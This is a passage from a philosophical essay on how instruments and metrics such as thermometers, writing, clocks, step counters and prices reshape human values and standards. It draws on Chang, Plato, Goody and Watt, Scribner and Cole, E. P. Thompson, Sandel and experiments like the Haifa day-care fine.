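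Their account belongs to research on technomoral change, which is change in moral norms, values or concepts that technology helps to bring about. Tsjalling Swierstra and two colleagues published a theory in 2009 that morality consists mostly of routines people follow without thinking. When technology disturbs these routines, people argue about them, and may or may not settle into new ones. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, object that routines can also change without any disturbance. They imagine a world where people urge each other to be chaste one year and, after the contraceptive pill arrives, celebrate reproductive autonomy the next. People in this world have no more difficulty with the change than someone adjusting to a move from the country to the city.

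Critics of metrics worry most about quiet changes like this. The man who came to prefer the treadmill to paddling with friends never faced a situation his old values could not handle. The weight he gave to steps simply rose. If Nguyen is right about value collapse, a dominant metric also makes unease less likely, because people stop looking at the things that might cause it. Inquiry therefore explains the response to Google Glass much better than it explains value capture. It also suggests a way to tell the two apart, which is whether people revised a standard to solve a problem or just drifted into a new standard.

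### How the thermometer came to correct the sense of warmth

Almost everyone thinks the thermometer changed a standard for the better. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, studied it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he says he began with a circular problem he could not escape. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, a scientist would have to plot its volume against the real temperature, which she cannot find without a thermometer she already trusts. A good theory of heat would help, but scientists needed thermometers to develop one.

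Chang's solution is epistemic iteration. People start from an imperfect standard, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard. With temperature, they started from the feeling of hot and cold. They noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when things felt warmer and fell when things felt colder. A device like this with no numbers on it is called a thermoscope, and at first people trusted it only because it agreed with what they felt.

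Scientists then found that the thermoscope sometimes disagreed with touch. In an old experiment, someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, waits, and moves both to a bucket of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. People who relied on touch already assumed that the same water could not be both, so touch had failed by their own standard. A thermoscope gives a single reading in that bucket, so scientists began to trust it over the sensation that had justified its use. Someone who shivers while the reading stays the same can now conclude that she has a fever.

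Chang thinks the old standard still limited what could replace it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes his requirement that a later standard show "sufficient agreement" with the earlier one. The later standard may contradict the earlier one in places, as in the lukewarm bucket, but nobody would have accepted a thermoscope whose reading regularly fell when people moved from snow to a fire.

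The next step was to add numbers. According to *Activation and Alignment* (2026), a study of the scientific revolution, Galileo treated the thermoscope he built around 1593 as a curiosity, and the physician Santorio Santorio gave it a scale around 1610. A shared scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Over the next century or so, candidates included melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water a still hand could endure. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards without reference to anyone else's.

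Thermoscopes helped with this problem because people could use them to check whether a supposed fixed point moved, even before anyone had agreed on numbers. The boiling point of water turned out to be less fixed than expected. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and found that the water then boiled at about 112°C. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, because the steam's temperature was much steadier.

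Even with fixed points, thermometer makers still had to choose a fluid. Thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 disagreed in between, so that when mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared them without relying on a disputed theory of heat. According to NYU's notes, he required that all thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury failed because the reading depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of crystal read 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass 354. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault still used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, in a place where their errors were too small to matter.

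At each stage, people checked the new standard against the existing one, and overruled the existing one only where they had found a specific fault in it. Thermometers also changed medicine. Gänger (2025), in *38°C*, quotes a Brazilian physician who warned in 1870 that a doctor who judged warmth by hand "might easily deceive himself". The physician also reported that doctors in all countries had accepted 37 degrees as the average normal temperature. *Activation and Alignment* says that more precise instruments eventually forced people to rethink disease itself. The thermometer had constitutive effects too, and few patients would want to undo them.

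Even so, thermometers did not completely replace felt warmth as a standard. In 1846 the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber argued that the body registers changes from its own zero point, the temperature of the skin, while a thermometer registers the heat of its mercury (Christensen 2014, *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics*). If Weber was right, the sensations in the lukewarm bucket accurately reflected how the water differed from each hand, rather than the water's own temperature. People still rely on such sensations to decide whether to put on a jumper.

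A step counter can improve on someone's judgement in a similar way, since most people do not remember how far they walked a few days ago. But the travellers who skipped the opera used their step counts to judge a whole holiday, and the device's consistency does not support that use. Regnault could treat agreement between thermometers as a sign of reliability because he assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. Two trackers that agree to the last step are probably both good at counting steps, but their agreement is not evidence that steps matter more than friendship.

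The requirement of "sufficient agreement" is the part of Chang's model that applies best to human standards. A standard on which cancelling dinner with a friend improves a holiday conflicts with what most travellers believed before the trip. But each revision of a standard might agree closely with the one before, and the last could still have little in common with the first. The requirement could also exclude good changes, such as Nguyen's discovery of jazz, if they depart sharply from a person's earlier taste.

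Chang accepts that iteration can fail, and gives alchemists' attempts to make gold as an example. He judges scientific progress by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and explanatory power, which he calls epistemic virtues, according to NYU's notes on the later chapters. His criterion is harder to apply to step counts or school rankings, because people who disagree about these often disagree about which qualities would make a standard better.

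### Whether a standard's history can justify it

Explaining how people came to hold a standard does not show that they should hold it. A historian could explain, step by step, how a scoreboard led an employer's staff to despise unscored work without showing that they were right to despise it. If standards always develop with their instruments, critics of a change cannot appeal to an original standard that no instrument had shaped, but it does not follow that every change is acceptable.

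Theorists of technomoral change generally distinguish explaining a change from judging it. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) does so, and allows four verdicts: progress, regress, morally neutral change, and uncertainty about which of these it is. Van de Poel gives the example of the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives because they did not want to contribute to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, and women could take it for reasons unconnected with casual sex, which made it less taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it. Van de Poel thinks this helps explain why sexual morality became more liberal, but he does not say whether the change was good or bad. A reader can accept his explanation and still welcome or regret the result.

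Swierstra and his colleagues developed their theory, according to Nickel and colleagues, to help people write plausible scenarios and reflect on whether future technologies would be desirable.

Van de Poel suggests judging a change of values by treating values as beliefs about what is valuable. The change is justified when new information or experience justifies the new belief. This test sensibly counts in favor of the woman whose app showed her that walking the dog was exercise. It counts against the treadmill convert, who learned nothing new about his friends or about running. But he might reply that he has a year's experience of living by his step count and likes it.

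Dewey answers that liking something does not settle whether it is good. In a 1929 chapter that the Gifford Archives reproduce as *The Construction Of Good*, he writes that the fact that something is desired "only raises the question of its desirability". He distinguishes calling something satisfying, which reports a feeling, from calling it satisfactory, which predicts that it will continue to serve. Whether it will depends on how it came about and what follows from it. A satisfaction may even be a warning. Dewey gives little authority to casual likings, which people have without knowing what produced them or where they lead. A preference that someone gradually picked up from a tracker without noticing fits this description well.

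The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that people test a value judgement by acting on it and seeing whether they value the results as they expected to. In its example, a woman who enjoys ice cream but gets stomach aches discovers that lactose is the cause. She considers giving up ice cream or taking pills, then settles on a lactose-free brand that tastes just as good. She now has a new preference and can give reasons for it.

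The treadmill convert could similarly ask how the tracker changed his preferences, go back to paddling for a month, and compare how he sleeps, how he feels on Sunday and whether his friends still call. Nguyen recommends much the same check, so the two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments about authenticity. Dewey also wanted people to consider the consequences for everyone. On that view, Nguyen's relative can object that she lost her companions at the opera, a complaint that would be hard to make using the tailoring argument.

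The test is usable for many everyday changes, particularly those that people can reverse for a while. It helps less once someone has fully adopted the new values, because he will judge the consequences by them. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that people inquiring into a situation judge it together with the values at stake, with no fixed standard outside both. Their judgement can still be meaningful, because someone who adopts a metric usually keeps other values and feelings that can count against it. People who had thermometers, for example, still felt hot and cold, so they could compare the readings with what they felt.

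The ice cream case is easy because the stomach ache hurts no matter what the woman thinks about ice cream. A man who now cares only about steps may feel no such pain. If he has lost his friends and does not miss them, his own experience will confirm his new standard, and most of the evidence against it will come from the friends. Dewey's test can detect that loss only if somebody asks his friends.

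## What writing and clocks did to human standards

Writing and clocks are bigger precedents than the thermometer for the view that standards normally develop with their instruments. Writing changed what people count as knowing something, and clocks changed what they count as a good day's work. Almost nobody would now give up either. Both had early critics. Whether today's critics of metrics can fairly be accused of repeating an old mistake depends on what those early critics feared and on who now decides whether they were right.

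### What Socrates feared from writing

Plato wrote the *Phaedrus* in the fourth century BC, more than 300 years after the Greeks adopted an alphabet. In it, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invents letters and offers them to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that letters will have the opposite effect. People will stop exercising their memories because they will rely on marks outside themselves, so Theuth has discovered an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding", in the Perseus Digital Library's translation. People will also read many things without a teacher, and so will seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant.

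Socrates also complains that written words, like lifelike figures in a painting, can't answer questions. They only repeat the same thing. They reach people who understand them and people who have no interest in them, and they need their author to defend them when a reader abuses them. Socrates prefers words that a teacher plants in the mind of a learner, who can defend them and knows when to speak and when to keep quiet.

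Part of Socrates' objection to writing is a prediction that memory will weaken without practice. The rest concerns the standard for knowing something. For Socrates, people know something when they can explain it and defend it under questioning. Someone who has only read about a subject may believe she knows it because she can repeat what she read. She would still say that she valued wisdom, but she would be applying an easier test for it, as in Nguyen's application capture.

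Plato did not reject all writing, and he made his complaint about it in a carefully written book. In a passage included in the online selection *Plato's Phaedrus*, Socrates says that there is no disgrace in writing, only in writing badly. He also allows a wise man to write reminders for his old age and for others who follow the same path.

### The standards that literacy may have created

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt made the best-known case that writing gave people new standards of consistency and criticism, in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963). They began with how societies without writing remember the past. In Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, people said around 1900 that the founder had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler of the whole state. Two of those divisions then disappeared. When researchers recorded the story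 again 60 years later, the founder had five sons. A story can change this way without anyone lying, because people remember what still matters to them and forget the rest, which keeps their account of the past consistent with the present.

Writing interferes with this process. British officials in Nigeria wrote down the long genealogies that the Tiv people used in court to settle rights and duties. Forty years later, the Tiv said that the written lists were wrong, while the officials treated them as records of fact. The two sides in effect had different standards for a correct genealogy. The Tiv needed it to fit people's current relationships, while the officials wanted it to match what someone had said 40 years earlier.

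Goody and Watt think that something similar happened in Greece on a much larger scale. Once the Greeks had written down the poems of Homer and Hesiod, readers could compare the stories and see that they conflicted. Around 500 BC, Hecataeus called the stories of the Greeks ridiculous and set out the version he believed. Thucydides later excluded claims about the past that he could not verify, and Plato and Aristotle worked out general rules for reasoning. In a later statement in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody explains that writing let people see what had been said and examine it.

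In *Orality and Literacy*, the literary scholar Walter Ong made the broader psychological claim that writing restructures consciousness. He listed nine features of thought in oral cultures, such as being situational rather than abstract. Olson, in *Language, Literacy, Mind*, calls the general idea the literacy hypothesis.

Goody and Watt were more cautious than this label suggests. They thought the evidence could hardly establish whether the alphabet caused the Greek innovations or was merely necessary for them, because so much else in Greece was changing at the time. They also thought literacy brought losses. A literate culture keeps accumulating texts, so each person knows only a tiny part of it and has to piece together her own outlook. They agreed with Plato that reading may affect people less deeply than conversation does.

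### What the Vai study found

Historical evidence of this kind cannot separate the effects of writing from the effects of everything that came with it. Studies of living people had a similar problem, because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn many other things. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found an exception among the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier and learned it from friends and relatives, without schools or professional teachers. Scribner and Cole did their fieldwork between 1973 and 1978, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), a review of their 1981 book on the results.

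LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of Cole's laboratory, reports three kinds of literacy among the Vai. About 20% could read the Vai script, 16% knew some Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and 6% had learned English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare unschooled readers of Vai with people who could not read and with people who had been to school.

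In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) describe giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and verbal reasoning, which earlier researchers had used as signs of abstract thought. People with more schooling did better, but people who could read only Vai did no better than people who could not read at all. In a second round, people defined words, reasoned through syllogisms and explained what was wrong with ungrammatical sentences. Vai readers did slightly better on some tasks, most consistently in explaining grammatical errors. According to the laboratory's history, this may be because Vai readers often discussed whether the phrases in a letter were proper Vai.

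Scribner and Cole then watched what people did with the script and designed tests to match. Vai readers mostly wrote letters, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and had each person explain it to someone who had never seen it, first face to face and then in a dictated letter. Men who could read Vai gave much fuller explanations in both forms than men who couldn't. In another test, people listened to sentences that a speaker had broken into separate syllables. Advanced readers understood these best, presumably because Vai writing has no spaces between words and readers have to work out where each word ends. When the speaker paused between whole words instead, the advanced readers had no advantage.

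Literacy had thus produced particular skills that carried over only to closely related tasks. On every task, some people who could not read also scored highly. These results are strong evidence that learning a script is not enough to change how a person thinks in general. They are much weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, whose argument concerned whole societies over centuries. The Vai did not produce texts for a wide public, and Scribner and Cole themselves warn against confusing the effects of literacy on history with its effects on an individual.

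Most of these tests measured skills, and a person can be good at spotting contradictions without caring about them. But the letters do show a standard developing with an instrument. A middle-aged farmer told the researchers that a good letter must first make the reader understand that the writer has something to tell him, so that he will pay attention. Vai readers followed the same rule when they explained the game aloud, starting with what kind of game it was. They had learned what a good explanation needs by writing to people far away, which suggests that the effects of a metric will also depend heavily on what people do with it.

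### How time became something to spend

The historian E. P. Thompson told a darker story about clocks in *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), which begins with people who measured time by tasks. In Madagascar, for example, half an hour was "a rice-cooking". When people work by task, the working day lasts as long as the job requires, and they mix work with conversation. An English weaver and farmer recorded in his diary that one day in January 1783 he wove two yards of cloth, walked to a nearby village, did odd jobs in the yard and wrote a letter.

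Employment changed this, because an employer who pays for a day wants all of it used. Workers began to distinguish their own time from their master's. Thompson writes that time became a currency that people spent rather than passed. The weaver's day looks wasteful to someone used to timed work.

Employers did much to impose clock time on workers. Around 1700, the Crowley ironworks had a code of more than 100,000 words, under which a monitor recorded each man's arrival and departure to the minute. The code required thirteen and a half hours of work a day, not counting time spent drinking, singing, reading the news and much else. It also forbade anyone to reckon by any clock except the monitor's, which a warden had to keep locked up. In some later textile mills, only the master and his son had a watch. One mill worker recalled that a man had to hand over his watch for telling the others the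 time.

Preachers and teachers made punctuality a virtue as well as a rule. The Puritan Richard Baxter told Christians in the 1670s to treat every minute as precious, and Methodist Sunday schools in York fined teachers who came late. In 1770, William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses at age four and keeping them busy for at least twelve hours a day. He hoped that constant employment "would at length prove agreeable and entertaining to them". Temple openly planned to change what children enjoyed, and he would have counted their enjoyment as success.

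Workers resisted for a long time. Shoemakers, weavers, miners and many others kept "Saint Monday", an unofficial holiday that could run into Tuesday, and then worked furiously to finish by Saturday. Later, workers accepted that they were selling their time and fought over how much of it they owed. In Thompson's account, the first generation of factory workers learned the importance of time from their masters, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay.

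Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off, also harmed some workers. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, the skilled men drank for the first two days of the week, and the women and children who worked for them then had to work fourteen or even sixteen hours a day. Thompson refused to say that life was better before or after the shift to clock time. He wanted historians to recognise that people had fought over the change, and that they lost some values as well as gaining others.

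### Earlier clocks and steadier workers

The geographers Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift think Thompson put the change much too late. In *Shaping the Day* (2009), they argue that people in England and Wales increasingly used equal clock hours from the late Middle Ages, and that by the 1600s they were dividing hours into smaller parts. Their evidence, as the historian A. Roger Ekirch describes it in a review, comes from almanacs, diaries, court records and merchants' ledgers. Markets, church services and curfews relied on clock time long before factories did. A 2009 article on their research in the family history magazine *Who Do You Think You Are?* cites the London physician Simon Forman, who recorded that his daughter was born at 40 minutes past four on a July morning in 1605.

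Court records also show that people used clock time alongside other ways of telling time. *Rhythms of Work* (Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,650 work tasks that witnesses and coroners mentioned in early modern England, 1,256 of them with an hour of the day. In a Cheshire case from 1662, Margaret Johnson said that she got up two hours before daylight, while her husband, a butcher, put it at about four o'clock. Other witnesses dated events by sheep shearing, a christening or the snow. Whittle and colleagues found that country people kept strikingly regular days and weeks. *Time and Work in Rural England, 1500-1700* (Hailwood, 2020) likewise concludes that the long hours and discipline of modern work may have had roots in traditional village life.

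Ekirch finds the case for early clock time powerful but thinks Glennie and Thrift overreach. He suspects that if they had searched as hard for evidence of natural timekeeping, they would have found many people still judging the hour by shadows, the sky and even the pupils of their sheep.

These findings seriously damage Thompson's picture of irregular workers who lived without clocks until factories arrived, but they do less damage to his account of values. A butcher could know it was four o'clock without thinking an idle hour was wasted. Thompson himself believed that most English parishes had a church clock by 1600, and that employers were timing work before clocks were common. The critics do add a point he underplayed, that many people took up clock time for their own purposes, such as getting to market. Clocks therefore provide two precedents. People gradually adopted a shared instrument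 because it helped them coordinate, and employers used that instrument to make workers accept a new idea of what they owed.

### Who is left to judge the change

Thamus tells Theuth that an inventor is too fond of his own invention to judge it well, and that someone else should decide whether it helps or harms its users. It is hard to find an outside judge of writing, because the scholars who assess literacy are all literate. They praise it for the consistency and critical thinking that, if Goody and Watt are right, it taught people to value. Clocks are similarly hard to judge from outside. Brayshay (2010), also reviewing *Shaping the Day*, remarks that most people find the division of the day into equal hours and minutes too obvious to notice.

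When a whole society has changed, its approval is weak evidence that the change was good. The satisfied treadmill convert posed the same problem, but he at least had friends who remembered what he used to be like. Psychologists can build this bias into their tests. Scribner and Cole complain that earlier researchers called the abilities they linked to literacy "higher" because those abilities resembled the later stages in psychologists' own theories of child development.

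Some evidence avoids this circularity. An instrument can serve purposes that people had before they adopted it. The Vai used their script to keep in touch with distant relatives and to record funeral gifts, which the family had to repay, and neither purpose depends on valuing literacy for itself. Some witnesses also knew both ways of life. Thompson quotes an old potter, a Methodist preacher who disapproved of Saint Monday and credited machinery with teaching northern workers to calculate and plan, but who also thought that the women and boys could not have survived the end of the week without the slack days at the start. His testimony is stronger evidence than general approval today because he saw some good in a custom he condemned.

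The precedents also leave out the failures. People remember writing and clocks because they lasted, but few recall that France's revolutionary government introduced a ten-hour day in 1793 and gave it up within two years. To see how this can mislead, suppose people once adopted 100 instruments that changed their standards, 50 for the better and 50 for the worse, and later kept 45 of the good ones and 5 of the bad. A historian who studied only the 50 survivors would find that 90% were improvements, although the figure for all 100 was 50%. A new metric has not been through this selection, so 50% would be the better guide to its prospects. The real numbers are unknown, and survival may not even favour good instruments, since one that mainly benefits the people in charge may last just as well.

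The histories of writing and clocks strongly support the claim that there was no original set of standards untouched by instruments, but they give much less support to the idea that a new metric will probably turn out well.

### How closely metrics resemble writing and clocks

The changes that came with writing and clocks were mostly slow. Plato was still arguing about writing more than three centuries after the Greeks adopted the alphabet, and English towns had public clocks about 400 years before the factories. Nguyen, by contrast, absorbed his profession's rankings within graduate school. A slow change gives people time to notice problems and adapt the instrument, but it can also be harder to see.

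A bigger difference is how much an instrument leaves its users to decide. People can write anything, including an attack on writing. Vai writers had no standard spelling, and they developed their own conventions for letters. A clock is far more rigid, but it only gives the hour, and people still have to decide what should happen then. A school ranking already contains a judgement about which schools are better, so anyone who takes it as given also accepts someone else's view of what matters in a school.

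This difference affects what people can do when one body controls the instrument. In Dundee, mill managers put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night. A worker with his own watch could catch them, which is presumably why managers were known to dismiss workers who carried one. Researchers have no similar way to show that the Danish points system gives a journal the wrong weight, because the weights are a decision about what to reward. Those who disagree have to challenge the people who made that decision.

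Older standards also survived alongside writing and clocks. Goody and Watt observe that even in literate societies people learn most of their values by talking to each other. Universities still question doctoral candidates in person, which is close to the test Socrates wanted. Thompson heard in 1967 that a few coopers in Burton-on-Trent still kept Saint Monday. He also pointed out that mothers of young children work by the task, because a baby does not follow a timetable. People like these can say from experience what timed work leaves out. Temple's plan for four-year-olds would have made such people much rarer, because children who had never known another rhythm would be unlikely to miss it.

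## What money and markets do to moral standards

A price is a metric that lets people compare a haircut, a painting and a kidney on a single scale. Money is the oldest metric that people apply to almost everything, and scholars were already arguing in the eighteenth century about whether it improves morals or spoils them. Unlike arguments about the history of writing and clocks, this one has also led to experiments.

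### How money becomes an end in itself

People usually want money for what it buys. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *Philosophy of Money* (1900), treats it as the most extreme case of a means that turns into an end. According to a commentary on the book on the blog Waggish, this happens because money is no use in itself but can be exchanged for many different things. Those possibilities together always seem greater than the one thing its owner finally buys, so she may come to value the money more than anything she could buy with it. Buying a coat can then feel like a loss, because she gives up everything else she could have bought.

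If Simmel is right, money can displace other values more easily than a step count can. A walker who no longer cares about her health may eventually wonder what the steps are for, but a saver can always answer that the money will be useful for whatever she comes to want. Because that answer is often true, it is hard to tell a prudent saver from someone who has forgotten what she was saving for. Simmel argued that how readily money displaces other values depends on the culture of the period.

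### What should not have a price

People who care little about getting rich can still put a price on the wrong things. *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a course handout from Pomona College, sets out the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that people properly value different goods in different ways. They use a hammer, respect a colleague and love a child, but a price shows only how much someone would give for each. Markets suit some values well, but selling certain things can make it impossible to value them in other ways. Anderson defines freedom as having a wide range of significant ways to express different valuations, so forbidding some sales may make people freer.

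Removing the option to buy or sell something can make people freer, because some ways of valuing things depend on what other people do. A market can therefore affect even people who dislike it and stay out of it. Suppose a woman minds her neighbour's children as a favour. If everyone else on the street starts charging by the hour, the neighbour may begin to see the favour as an unpaid bill, even though the woman has never asked for money.

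Qizilbash (2019) connects this argument with what the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel calls the corruption argument. Sandel (2013) distinguishes it from an argument about fairness, using the example of queues in Washington. Congress gives the public free seats at its hearings, first come, first served. Lobbyists pay companies to hire people, some of them homeless, to stand in line for them. One company charged $50 an hour, and when the Supreme Court heard the same-sex marriage cases in 2013, a place in the courtroom cost about $6,000.

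The fairness objection to paid line-standing is that rich lobbyists crowd out ordinary citizens. A government could answer it by taxing the lobbyists and giving everyone else vouchers for line-standing services. Sandel thinks something would still be wrong, because access to Congress would still be for sale when it ought to express equal citizenship. To corrupt a good, in his sense, is to treat it according to "a lower mode of valuation than is appropriate". People can do this without any lasting change in their standards, but Sandel thinks that markets also change the standards of the people who use them. For example, a law professor has proposed letting countries pay one another to take in refugees. The scheme might rescue more people, but Sandel fears it would encourage governments to see refugees as burdens to unload or as sources of income.

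Sandel accepts that the corruption argument needs an account of what each good is for. That is easy to give for goods like friendship, since a hired friend is not a real one, but much harder elsewhere. A bought kidney, for example, works as well as a donated one. Debra Satz, a philosopher who has also written a book on the limits of markets, agrees with Sandel that markets shape culture. But she objects in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that worries about corruption offer little guidance about where to use markets and where to use something else.

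### Whether people can change what a price means

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject such arguments, which they call semiotic objections. These objections hold that selling something is wrong because of what the sale communicates, even when it harms or exploits nobody. Brennan summarises their reply in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015). They argue that what a sale communicates is a convention, like the meaning of a word, and that conventions can be harmful. Suppose a well-regulated market in kidneys would save many lives without exploiting anyone, and the only remaining objection is that selling organs expresses disrespect for the body. Then, they argue, people are dying for the sake of a convention, and the culture should revise it. They point out that people once had similar objections to life insurance and anaesthesia, and later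 gave them up.

Their evidence that these meanings are conventions comes mostly from anthropology and history. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Meaning of Money* (2015), an excerpt from their book, the Merina people of Madagascar do not consider cash a less thoughtful gift than an object. Merina men are also expected to give their wives cash after sex, and failing to do so shows disrespect. The Merina distinguish marriage from prostitution by whether the relationship is serious or casual, not by whether money changes hands.

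The excerpt also draws on the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who studies how people earmark money, setting some of it apart and treating it differently from the rest. Between the 1870s and the 1930s, she writes, Americans turned cash into "a sentimental gift, expressing care and affection". It mattered who gave the money, when and how they gave it, and how the recipient spent it. A dollar from an aunt at Christmas could buy as much as a dollar of wages, but the family might have been upset if the recipient spent it on coal.

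Money is rigid in the way that worries Nguyen, because a dollar has to count as a dollar everywhere, but people can still decide what a particular dollar means by earmarking it. Earmarking also gives some support to Anderson. Families presumably made so many rules for gift money because they wanted to keep affection separate from trade. They showed that the separation can survive the use of cash if people work to maintain it.

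Layman (2016) gives the best answer to Brennan and Jaworski in *Expressive Objections to Markets*. Layman accepts that symbols are conventions but denies that Sandel's objection is about symbols. In Layman's example, a man's father bakes him a pie. If the man sees the pie as a gift, he will think he has a reason to thank his father. His thanks come from how he values the pie and need not symbolise anything. In the same way, someone who bids for a child at an auction applies the norms of buying and selling to a child, whatever people take the bid to mean. Layman adds that a cruel joke about one's mother would be disrespectful even in a culture that took such jokes as a sign of strength.

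This version of the objection also accounts for the Merina case. A husband who leaves money because he respects his wife is not treating her as something to buy, so Layman's objection does not apply to him. The objection concerns the attitude behind a payment, and the same banknote can go with different attitudes. Layman does not try to show that any particular market fails this test. Showing that an adoption auction fails it would require an argument about how people ought to value children.

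For some goods, a change of convention would not help. When Brennan and Jaworski published their book, they offered acknowledgements in it for sale. Sparks replies in *Can't Buy Me Love* that he would not want one, because an acknowledgement is worth having when the author is grateful for real help. Payment gives the author a different reason to write the same words. A reader who buys an acknowledgement when she could earn one therefore shows that she prefers the bought kind. Sparks concedes that a purchase is often weak evidence of that preference, since the better version may be unavailable or take years to get.

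Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, distinguishes two senses of "means". Smoke on the horizon means fire because fire causes smoke. It can also mean that war is coming, if people have agreed on that signal. People can change the signal, but they can't change the fact that fire causes smoke. Jonker thinks that Brennan and Jaworski defeat objections to what a market signals by convention, but not objections to what it causes. If paying for intimacy makes people less capable of it, a new convention about payment will not repair the damage. Whether markets have such effects is partly a question for experiments.

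### The day-care fine

The most famous evidence that a price can drive out a moral standard comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). In 1998 they studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with their children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

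| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled in the centres that introduced a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The further rise in the last four weeks was too small to distinguish from chance. Even then, parents collected their children on time about nine times in ten, so the fine affected a minority of pickups.

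Sandel takes the study as evidence of a changed norm. In his view, parents had felt guilty about making a teacher wait, and the fine let them think of lateness as a service they were paying for. Gneezy and Rustichini offer this explanation too. They suggest that parents at first saw the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse, but felt free to buy as much of her time as was convenient after the fine was introduced. If so, parents should have become punctual again when the fine was removed. The explanation therefore needs an extra norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for their continued lateness in the last four weeks.

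Their other explanation involves no change of values and could hold even if parents were entirely selfish. The parents' contract gave the closing time but not the penalty for lateness. A parent who was late too often might have feared that the centre would expel her child. Parents learned from the small fine that the centre would probably do nothing worse. They still knew this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again. Gneezy and Rustichini also mention that one more late parent is little extra trouble for a teacher who is already waiting for others, so lateness may have sustained itself once enough parents were late.

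"A Fine Is a Price" concludes that its data cannot settle whether lateness rose because the fine changed parents' values or because it gave them new information about penalties. The study counted late pickups, which does not show whether parents felt guilty. New information explains more simply why lateness persisted after the fine was removed, although that persistence may look like the clearest sign of a lasting change in values. A better test would be to tell parents at every centre in advance what the worst penalty for lateness was, and then introduce a fine at only some of the centres. If lateness still rose at those centres, new information about penalties could not be the reason.

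Another of their experiments gives some support to the changed-norm account. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer. Those people answered fewer questions correctly than a group offered only the flat fee. Fear of an unknown penalty seems unlikely to explain this, so the tiny payment may have changed how people saw the task. But the experiment shows only that they tried less hard for an hour or so.

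The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, *La construction d'une sanction*, 2014). Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the fine, and it explained the policy by describing the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

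This was a comparison of one year with the next, without random assignment, and the town took all these measures at once. Both explanations of the Haifa result also fit this one. The town's message may have kept lateness a wrong done to the staff, and parents knew from the threat of exclusion that something worse than a fine could follow. Still, the result shows that a fine does not always become permission to be late.

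### Experiments with mice and donations

Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested the effect of markets on morals in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They gave people in Germany a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers bought and looked after any that participants saved. When people decided alone, 46% accepted €10 and let the mouse die. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

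Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone had done so once, while the buyers and sellers had bargained for ten rounds, so the higher figure might come from repetition and not from the market. They ran a new experiment in Zurich that tested both individual decisions and markets, each with one round and with ten. In the market versions, two people bargained over how to split 20 Swiss francs, while in the others, one person decided which splits to accept and a partner had no say. This time, people who took the money gave up a donation of 60 francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India.

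| Willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decision | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing individual decisions in one round with bargaining over ten rounds gives almost the same gap that Falk and Szech found. Repetition had a large effect, but the market had no significant effect when the number of rounds was held constant.

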